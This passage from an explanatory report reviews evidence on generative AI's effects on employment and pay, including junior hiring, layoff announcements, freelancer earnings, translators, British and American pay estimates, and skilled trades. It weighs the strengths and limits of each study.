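Hosseini and Lichtinger were surprised at how early the decline began. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Their data cannot test this explanation, but if it is right, junior workers lost work because of forecasts, and hiring could recover if those forecasts were too optimistic about AI.

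Firms may also be changing what junior jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI. The average advertised job became less exposed during 2023, and exposure had only partly recovered by mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023, about half of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about 40% from firms rewriting the tasks in jobs they still offered. Employers changed junior posts in both ways. They adjusted senior posts earlier, mostly by changing which ones they advertised.

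Evidence from other countries is mixed. Meng and Chen cite French contract data that show less hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs, but also fewer terminations. They also cite a Danish study that found no decline in early-career employment specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

### The graduates of 2026

By summer 2026, AI agents were far better than the chatbots of 2023, and many people expected the 2026 graduates to struggle. Unemployment among recent American graduates had already reached 5.6% early that year, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR.

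Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

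The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 in occupations that people can do from home.

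This null result is compatible with the payroll findings. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and took a job in a café is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. Three of the four earlier summers also came after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline would already include a gradual loss. The study does rule out a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026 of the kind some business leaders had predicted.

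### What would settle the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like monthly records of every worker in the country, with ages and occupations. These would show whether the young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's client firms had found similar jobs elsewhere, but not why the firms had stopped hiring them.

Meng and Chen argue that this requires knowing which vacancies employers advertised, who started, whether employers replaced people who left, and why jobs ended. Researchers also need to know how much AI each workplace was using before it made these decisions.

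Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. In the strongest test, a large employer with hundreds of similar offices would randomly choose which ones get AI agents now and which get them in two years, then compare how many beginners each group hires. Interest rates, remote work and the quality of graduates would affect both groups equally.

If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right that firms cut hiring in anticipation, managers in the waiting offices might also stop recruiting, and a comparison based on a lottery would understate the effect. The lottery would also cover only the offices in the experiment, so it would miss any jobs that rejected applicants may find at other firms. Feigenbaum and Gross could examine this for telephone operators because the census recorded all young women, including those AT&T never hired.

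## What economy-wide data show and what they can rule out

National data cover people of all ages wherever they work, including the graduates whom large firms turned away. So far they show little sign of widespread job loss. American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the expected 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But interest rates, trade and much else also affect total employment, so economists must look for AI's effect in more detailed figures.

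### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts the AI total for January to November at 142,393, which is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

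The technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian announced large layoffs in 2026 that they linked to AI. More recently, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, and the insurer Allstate plans cuts as part of an AI efficiency project.

These counts are weak evidence of displacement. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, and the use of AI at work did not grow nearly that fast. A few large plans probably explain the jump, since consumer products companies alone announced 16,807 cuts that month for all reasons, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Announced cuts are also only plans. Procter & Gamble has until 2030 to make its cuts, and could make many of them by not replacing people who leave.

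Companies choose which reason to give for layoffs, and citing AI can make them look good. Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast say that a layoff plan citing AI should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Laid-off workers rarely blame AI when Gallup asks them, though they may not know why their employer cut their job.

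The AI total for 11 months is also small, lower than the roughly 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits that Americans file in an ordinary week. AI's share of announced cuts has grown partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. If the overall total had stayed the same, AI would account for about 12% of cuts instead of 21%.

The count can also be too low, because a company can stop hiring without announcing it. Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR.

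### The mix of occupations

If AI were removing office jobs on a large scale, a shrinking share of workers would hold them. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, therefore tracks changes in the mix of occupations in the United States. One measure of change is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. For example, if clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers while nurses and programmers each gained one percentage point, 2% of workers would have to switch.

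The Budget Lab's researchers found that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. They expected large-scale automation to reduce the number of people in the jobs at greatest risk, but found no such reduction. A May 2026 Budget Lab report compared exposed occupations with a weighted blend of others, using data up to the first quarter of 2026, and again found no clear relative decline.

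*How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) makes a similar comparison using the Current Population Survey. It estimates that employment in exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the comparison group between early 2022 and early 2026, with a margin of error from about 5% less growth to about 8% more. The same calculation for 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, gave a range almost as wide. The survey can therefore rule out a collapse in office work, but it could easily miss a relative loss of a few per cent.

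### Danish workers and workplaces

American studies mostly infer AI use from people's occupations. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers directly, in 11 highly exposed occupations that included accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, so strict labour law is unlikely to be hiding an effect.

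Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated effects close to zero on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. A superseded version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), gave a tighter limit of 1%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains, and no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

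Studying only people who use chatbots at work could miss those who lose out because a firm never hired them. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that do not. The two groups did not differ in employment, total wages, hiring or departures, either overall or among early-career workers. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall.

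Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI. They identified adopters from job advertisements, which Humlum and Vestergaard doubt are a good guide to who uses chatbots. Even if they are right, the American firms may be a better sample for studying displacement, because a firm that hires an AI specialist may be trying to replace some work, while a firm that encourages chatbots may only want its staff to be faster.

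The Danish comparison would also miss any effect that reaches all firms equally. If employers everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, the adopters would look no different from the rest.

Jobs did change in other ways. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users in workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers, but too few people moved to affect the average.

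The study's main weakness is that its records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could take over long pieces of office work. Its null result therefore applies to workers with chatbots.

### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims show dismissals sooner than most other data. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts California's claims each month by how exposed the claimants' occupations are to AI. Researchers at the University of California's California Policy Lab developed the tracker with the state's employment department.

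Up to May 2026 they found no surge in claims from exposed occupations across the state, and no significant rise in those occupations' share of all claims compared with the years before the pandemic. In September the three-month average was falling, from about 52,200 to 49,900 claims when exposure was scored by what AI could do, and from 71,800 to 65,300 when it was scored by recorded use.

The results for smaller groups are less reassuring. After ChatGPT's release, claims rose among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations and stayed high through May 2026, while the trend for workers with low exposure did not noticeably change. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were especially high in information and professional services.

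Layoffs caused by AI would probably appear first among these workers. But technology companies, many of them in the Bay Area, also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. The tracker cannot separate the two causes, because both would raise claims from the same people. It also leaves out anyone who has never held a job, so it cannot detect a loss that comes mainly from weaker hiring, like the one the payroll study of young workers found.

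### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and take three months to find another, about 3% are unemployed at any time. If the search takes four months instead, unemployment rises to about 4%.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic, an AI company, has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, and the study's exposure score is based partly on its customers' use of Claude. The employment data are public, however, so others can check the result. Meng and Chen estimated that from November 2022 to January 2026 unemployment rose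 0.2 percentage points more in the exposed group, with a range from −0.15 to +0.6.

The unemployment rate is a poor way to detect gradual job losses from AI. Meng and Chen assume that only a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment, and that 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either because they find a job or because they stop looking. If AI removed jobs steadily for three years, then on average only about 28 people would be unemployed for every 1,000 jobs lost so far. The test in the Anthropic study could detect a gap in unemployment only if it was about one percentage point or larger, which would take a very large loss of jobs.

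By contrast, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, part of the US central bank, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers (Kaymak, 2026, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*). People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs than before, but they do not lose jobs any faster. This need not contradict the Anthropic study, which could easily have missed a small rise. Kaymak also measures exposure by what AI can do, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory count recorded use.

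Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had already found that people are leaving unemployment more slowly. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to this slowdown. Job-finding rates fell most for people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But that group is too small to explain the national decline, and less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023, according to a companion paper, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

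Everyone is taking longer to find a job, including plumbers and care workers, whose work is less exposed to AI. If AI were the only cause, they would be finding jobs as quickly as before, so part of the extra delay in exposed occupations may come from whatever is slowing hiring in general.

The Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that employment had fallen with exposure to AI only among younger workers, with at most a slight effect on total unemployment. It traced the young workers' decline mainly to fewer people, such as new graduates, moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. The longer job searches Kaymak found instead affect people who are already unemployed. Both effects would follow from employers advertising fewer jobs.

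### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of a shortfall in white-collar jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, an American research organisation that studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) find that the United States has about 31.9 million such jobs, but would have 33.4 million if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path. They say the gap comes from people not being hired rather than from layoffs.

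The size of the shortfall depends on how that path continues after 2019. The table shows how it changes if white-collar employment would have grown slightly faster or slower than the old trend over the seven years since then:

| Growth after 2019 without AI | Expected jobs now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points a year faster than the trend | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Same as the 2005–2019 trend | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
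| 0.25 points a year slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 0.5 points a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |

If growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be no shortfall. An ageing workforce could account for some slowing. The starting year also matters. The period from 2005 includes a deep recession, so a trend line drawn from 2010, when the recovery was beginning, would probably be steeper and make the shortfall larger.

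The fall in white-collar employment does not depend on any trend line. Such employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may have contributed. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but almost unchanged in the wider economy. This is closer to evidence of AI's effect, though those industries may also have hired the most during the pandemic.

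The Burning Glass Institute subtitled the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is more definite than these caveats allow. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, RAISE US is a non-profit that started in 2026 with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. An organisation with that purpose has some reason to see the problem as serious, and some of its partners sell the technology.

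### How much displacement the null results leave open

To find out how much the American null results rule out, Meng and Chen asked whether the data could reveal the resulting fall in employment if employers turned every hour saved with AI into job cuts.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours and saving time equal to 1.4 to 2.2% of their total hours. Each hour of AI use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour, or 0.36 hours on the dates that match the Budget Lab comparison. If employers cut jobs by the full amount of time saved, employment in an occupation would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of its working hours spent using AI.

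Meng and Chen assume that AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure, and their figures imply that the share of working time spent using AI is about 13 percentage points higher in the exposed group. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in that group would end up a little under 5% behind the other group's (13 × 0.36). The survey data are compatible with a gap of up to 5%, so they cannot rule this out.

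Meng and Chen express the result per unit of AI time. They also repeated the exercise for a comparison designed by Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the payroll study of young workers:

| Comparison | Largest fall the data allow | Fall if all saved time became job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same, after removing the 2015–2019 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
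| Chandar's design, late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

An analysis of 686 occupations with a different government dataset could not exclude full conversion either.

The upper limits are the largest losses the data can't rule out, not estimates of what happened. In the Budget Lab design, the exposed jobs grew slightly faster than the others, and the data fit no displacement just as well. But if the full 1.4 to 2.2% of hours turned into job losses, the effect would be large. In a country with about 160 million workers, it would equal 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs, more than the white-collar shortfall.

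The margin in the Budget Lab design is narrow, and small choices could change the answer. In an earlier run, the version without the 2015–2019 trend excluded full conversion, but it no longer did so when Meng and Chen increased the number of random resamples from 499 to almost two million. They acknowledge that they also chose several parts of the method after seeing the results.

The calculation also relies on these assumptions:

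- Workers' own reports of the time they save are accurate, and the people in the time-use survey are comparable with those in the employment data.
- Employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation.
- Without AI, exposed and less exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate.
- Displaced workers do not move into the comparison group.
- AI hours are proportional to observed exposure.

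The last assumption is probably the weakest. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI hours rose only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as Meng and Chen assume. If this also holds for individual occupations, the exposed group uses only a little more AI than the comparison group. Even full conversion would then produce only a small gap between the two groups, and the surveys would rule out less than the table suggests.

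The Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen calculate that the share of workers using chatbots was about 35 percentage points higher in workplaces that encouraged their use, and that users saved about 3% of their hours, so the extra use saved roughly 1% of all working time. Humlum and Vestergaard's results rule out early-career job losses larger than about 0.36% of staff, so at most about a third of the extra time saved could have become job cuts for young workers. This assumes that the extra users saved as much time as the average user and that older workers kept their jobs.

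American surveys should become more useful as people use AI more. If time spent using AI doubled and each hour still saved as much, full conversion would leave exposed jobs about 9% behind, a gap that surveys of the present size could detect. Meng and Chen also want the trackers to publish AI hours for each occupation, so that researchers no longer have to infer them from exposure scores.

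## Pay of freelancers, creative workers and salaried staff

AI can lower what people earn without removing their jobs, as the power loom probably did to the hand-loom weavers. Freelancers are the closest modern equivalent to the weavers, because clients pay them by the piece. Employers rarely cut salaries outright, so a firm that wants to spend less on salaried staff usually has to dismiss people or wait for them to leave. A freelancer's client sets a price for each job and can switch to a chatbot without notice.

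Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects of AI, but a poor guide to how large the effects will be elsewhere. A freelance job is often a single task, such as proofreading a brochure, whereas a salaried proofreader usually has other duties that AI can't do.

### The first months after ChatGPT

Upwork matches clients with freelancers around the world for short, mostly remote jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, using difference-in-differences. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others.

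Designers, image editors and artists lost almost the same amounts, 2.1% of jobs and 5.2% of earnings, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. A coincidence is less likely because the two groups lost work after different releases.

The 2% figure probably understates the loss. Most of these freelancers start no new job in most months, and the researchers transformed the job counts in a way that does not give true percentages when so many are zero. Their separate estimates, which are easier to interpret, show that a writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by about 10%, and that those who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply about 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The study also includes only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so it misses anyone who had already given up.

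Freelancers with higher past earnings or better ratings lost at least as much work as the rest, and there was weak evidence that they lost more. Hui and colleagues suggest that top freelancers were the easiest to undercut because they charged more and did not cut their prices much. Another possibility is that weaker freelancers used AI more and improved. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they had no data on who used AI.

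Other early studies found larger falls, partly because they counted what clients advertised or spent. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job postings on a large platform. According to Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), clients posted 21% fewer writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, compared with manual-intensive jobs, in the eight months after ChatGPT came out. Image-creation postings dropped by 17% once image generators appeared. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that monthly transaction value in affected markets fell by 31.5%. Clients cut back at once, but freelancers left more slowly, so competition for the remaining work increased. If 100 jobs attract 500 bidders and then 80 jobs attract 480, the number of bidders per job rises from five to six, and clients can offer less.

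*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancing in Kenya, points out that broad categories such as "text" and "programming" can hide large differences between tasks. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) sorted about 3 million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into narrower skill groups, some that AI could replace, some it could complement and some it barely affected. Del Rio-Chanona, who also worked on that study, reports its results in a review with other colleagues. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation was 20 to 50% below its expected path, with the largest falls in short jobs. Demand for machine learning grew by 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Total demand for freelancers kept growing, but demand for beginners fell even in the skills that AI complements.

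All these results are early, since the data end in 2023, when AI could draft an article but not carry out a long project as an agent.

### What clients still pay for

A newer study by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients advertise on Upwork. Both companies have an interest in the findings, since OpenAI sells a possible substitute for freelancers and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring them. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3% of Upwork postings. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall.

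Video and animation, which people rarely do in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. Illustrators did less well than animators. Art and illustration is much more common in ChatGPT than on Upwork, and its share of postings fell slightly in the year to mid-2026. (Many illustrators also object that companies trained image generators on their work, which is a separate dispute.)

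Of the 63 kinds of work compared, 43 fitted the pattern in which clients advertise less of the work that people use ChatGPT for. Another 14 lost share although people seldom use ChatGPT for them, and six gained share although people use it for them a lot, so replacement by ChatGPT explains only part of the change. The measure of ChatGPT use is rough because it includes personal conversations, such as a request for a birthday message that the user would not have hired a freelancer to write. The baseline is early 2023, so the comparison misses any work that clients moved to ChatGPT in its first weeks.

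AI-related postings, which ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI output, have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings for the same kind of work in the same month. A budget is what a client offers for a whole project, and larger projects usually take more hours, so this does not mean that a freelancer who learns to use AI will earn 52% more. Chin and colleagues also cite earlier Upwork research in which simple jobs done with AI became more common but paid less.

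### When everyone has the same tools

Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, who sell design, programming and marketing work online. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelancers, and 13 said both.

The freelancers described gains but also falling prices. One had belonged to a community of freelancers with an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but by 2025 people were charging one to three dollars. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut everyone else, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another said that when she asked clients why they had offered less, they replied that they could do the work with AI too.

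Hasan calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but clients and competitors use it too, so the work looks easier and its price falls. Suppose a designer makes ten logos a week at $5 each, and each takes an hour. With AI a logo takes 20 minutes, but the price falls to $2. Her hourly pay rises from $5 to $6, but her ten logos bring in $20 instead of $50. To earn as much as before, she would have to sell 25 a week while everyone else is also trying to sell more.

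Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan recruited them through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The interviews therefore describe how AI could push prices down, but they cannot show how often it does. Hasan sensibly proposes tracking what clients offer for the same kind of task over time, which counts of postings cannot show.

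### Translators

Before ChatGPT, translation agencies were already running texts through machine translation and hiring translators to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. Hui and colleagues cite research that found translators lost work after Google introduced its machine translation. The decline in translation work therefore began before AI chatbots, which probably made it worse.

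Rajpal (2026) explains in *From Producing to Validating* that post-editing pays less per word than translating from scratch. Whether a translator loses income therefore depends on how much faster the work goes. An imaginary translator who translates 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word earns $250. If an agency pays 40% less for post-editing, she has to finish about 4,170 words a day to earn the same, or two-thirds more. That may be easy with a washing-machine manual, but with a contract she may be no faster, because the machine draft reads well and she has to compare every sentence with the original to find the mistakes. If half her work moved to post-editing and she worked no faster, her income would fall by 20%, even if she kept all her clients.

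A freelance translator may also lose clients. The 20 to 50% shortfall that Teutloff and colleagues found covers both translation and writing, and it measures demand for freelancers, not their incomes. Someone who mostly translates long legal documents may have noticed little change, while someone who relied on short product descriptions may have lost most of their work. Cheaper translation could also lead companies to translate more text, which would create more post-editing work, but at the lower rate.

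The low pay for post-editing is harder to explain. According to Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, pay should hold up if the remaining work is the hard part, and spotting mistakes in fluent text is hard. Rajpal argues that clients see correction as easy work, and cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same. Clients may also be unable to tell good post-editing from bad. If nobody at a company reads Japanese, it has little reason to pay extra for a more careful translator when it orders a manual in Japanese.

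Rajpal expects the problem to get worse because freelancers learn mainly through paid work. Those who only correct machine drafts get less practice at writing or translating, and better AI will need fewer corrections. Rajpal supports this argument with an ongoing interview study but does not measure loss of skill. The argument is strongest for beginners. A translator with 20 years' experience already has the judgement that correction requires, but it is hard to see how someone who has only ever corrected machine drafts would acquire it.

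### Beginners' pay and the value of experience

Beginners may also gain from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a firm that gradually gave them an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. The least experienced agents gained most, while the best and most experienced gained little. The researchers think the assistant passed on some of what the best agents knew, so that new agents learned in weeks what would otherwise have taken months.

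Economists use the term skill levelling when AI raises beginners' output more than experts'. Its effect on pay depends on what happens to the price of the work. Suppose a beginner solves two customer problems an hour and an expert solves three, and each earns five dollars per problem. With AI, the beginner solves 2.6 an hour and the expert still solves three.

| Hourly pay | Without AI | With AI, same pay per problem | With AI, pay per problem down 23% |
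|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | $10 | $13 | $10 |
| Expert | $15 | $15 | $11.55 |

With AI, the expert's advantage over the beginner shrinks from 50% to about 15% in both cases. If pay per problem stays the same, the beginner earns 30% more and the expert loses nothing. If it falls by 23%, the expert earns 23% less, the beginner earns the same as before, and the employer or its customers get the entire gain.

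Pay could rise because beginners become worth more to employers, who should compete to hire them. Training also costs less, so people can earn a full wage sooner. But pay could fall if, as with inventory clerks' work, so many people can do customer support that employers have no reason to pay extra for ten years' experience.

So far the evidence fits a shrinking pay premium for experience better than a rise in beginners' pay. Top freelancers on Upwork were not protected from AI's effects, and clients wanted fewer beginners even in growing fields. In American payroll data, base pay hardly changed, while firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. But clients on Upwork can replace a freelancer altogether, whereas the customer-support agents were still needed to talk to customers. Levelling is most likely to raise beginners' pay where employers still need a person for each customer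 and have trouble hiring enough people.

### The British pay premium

Salaries respond more slowly than freelance rates, so researchers have to look for pay that rises less than it otherwise would. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) used British surveys in which workers rated how important each of up to 44 activities was in their own job. They had an AI model estimate how likely generative AI was to cut the time for each activity by at least a quarter, then combined the ratings and estimates into an index from 0 to 1, so two people with the same job title can have different scores.

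Jobs more exposed to AI pay more, but this premium fell by 11.6% between 2017 and 2023–24. This does not mean that anyone's pay fell by that much. In 2017 a job that scored 0.1 higher on the AI exposure index paid about 27% more an hour than an otherwise similar one, and by 2023–24 it paid about 24% more. In a simpler comparison, pay in the more exposed half of jobs fell about 6% relative to pay in the less exposed half.

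The survey has no wave between 2017 and 2023–24, so nobody can tell whether the premium began to shrink before ChatGPT. The pandemic also came between the two waves, as did large rises in the minimum wage, which lifted pay in many of the least exposed jobs. Allowing for the minimum wage left the estimate about the same but less precise. For AI to explain the whole decline, it would have had to change pay within about a year, even though only 19% of workers used AI-powered software at work in late 2023.

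The evidence on British job advertisements is stronger because the figures are monthly. Henseke and colleagues compared advertisements for each occupation in each local area before and after ChatGPT's release. The link between exposure to AI and advertising had been fairly stable since 2017, even through the pandemic, but then turned clearly negative. By the second quarter of 2025, advertisements were about 5.5% lower than the earlier relationship predicted, or roughly 84,000 fewer a month. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influences a whole local area or a broad occupational group equally. But it cannot rule out that higher interest rates hurt the most exposed jobs within each group more than the rest.

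### Apollo's estimate for American pay

The best-known American estimate comes from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 11 occupations that score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure to AI with 310 less exposed ones. They report that pay after inflation grew 6.7 percentage points less in the exposed group after 2023, with no clear effect on the number of jobs. They conclude that employers are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. They estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million workers.

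The 6.7% figure depends heavily on the score at which an occupation counts as highly exposed. The main result uses a cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.4, the effect shrank to 1.9%, and with 0.6 it was 1.7% and no longer statistically clear. The main result is more than three times as large as either estimate, although Edlich and Slok describe it as lying between the two.

The paper's main estimate, 6.7%, probably uses the exposure score itself rather than a comparison of high- and low-exposure occupations. The paper also gives a separate estimate for blue-collar occupations, which such a comparison couldn't produce because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If so, 6.7% is the gap between a job with no recorded AI use and one where AI is used for everything. No occupation scores that high. The 11 highly exposed occupations average 0.63, compared with 0.17 for all occupations,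 so the estimated gap between the two groups would be about 3%, and the loss per worker would be proportionately smaller.

The paper's figures by occupation are also hard to reconcile with a large fall in pay. Among the five most exposed occupations, real pay fell only for computer programmers, by 6.1%. It rose by between 2.1% and 3.2% for customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists and market research analysts, more than for the average occupation. However, programmers, data entry keyers and customer service representatives did lose jobs.

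The wage data are another weakness. They come from a US government survey designed to measure pay at one point in time, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs it, does not encourage comparisons between years, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. Each year's figures combine six survey rounds from the previous three years. Edlich and Slok treat 2023 as the first year after ChatGPT's release, but that year's figures use rounds from November 2020 to May 2023, and five of the six came before the release. Combining rounds should make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. But the Bureau also switched to a new list of occupations between 2019 and 2021, in the middle of the period Apollo studied, so some occupations are not comparable over time.

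Even if the gap is real, AI may not have caused it by doing people's work. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that companies building data centres have been competing for electricians and construction workers, which may have raised pay in the less exposed group. It also suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people makes workers afraid to ask for a rise or change jobs. Something similar happened to the Bangladeshi freelancer whose clients said they could use AI instead. In both cases, the belief that AI could do the work can be enough to lower pay, whether or not it can.

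## Electricians, plumbers and other skilled trades

Generative AI can do little of an electrician's job, and the companies building AI data centres need many electricians, so the skilled trades look safer than office work. Young Americans were told for years to learn to code, but the television presenter Mike Rowe now says that AI is coming for the coders and not for welders or plumbers, as Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* reports. Whether a trade is a good choice depends on what keeps AI out of it and on what happens to pay if many people enter it.

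### What keeps AI out

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Electricians*, updated in November 2026, lists the main duties as reading technical diagrams, installing wiring, finding faults with testing devices, and making repairs with hand and power tools. Most of this work is in a different place each time. Wiring a new building is often easier than maintaining an old one, because the wires are still accessible. In an old house the electrician has to find the fault and then reach it, sometimes in a cramped space or high above the ground.

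The work also requires manual skill, and AI has little data to learn it from. An electrician can feel when a cable has snagged inside a wall, but hardly anyone records the forces and movements involved, and repair manuals leave them out. Paralegals may also rely on tacit knowledge, but much of their work ends up in documents that software can process.

The law is another barrier to automation. Most American states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence, and their work has to meet state and local building rules. If bad wiring starts a fire, the contractor may be liable, which gives firms a reason to keep a qualified person in charge even where software could help. Legislators could relax these rules, but the physical difficulties would remain.

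A chatbot can help tradespeople with office work such as estimating the price of a job, scheduling visits, ordering parts, looking up the building code and sending invoices. It can also suggest causes for a set of test readings, but a person still has to open the panel, take the readings and judge whether the suggestion makes sense. None of the workers whom Bick and colleagues surveyed used AI to inspect electrical systems.

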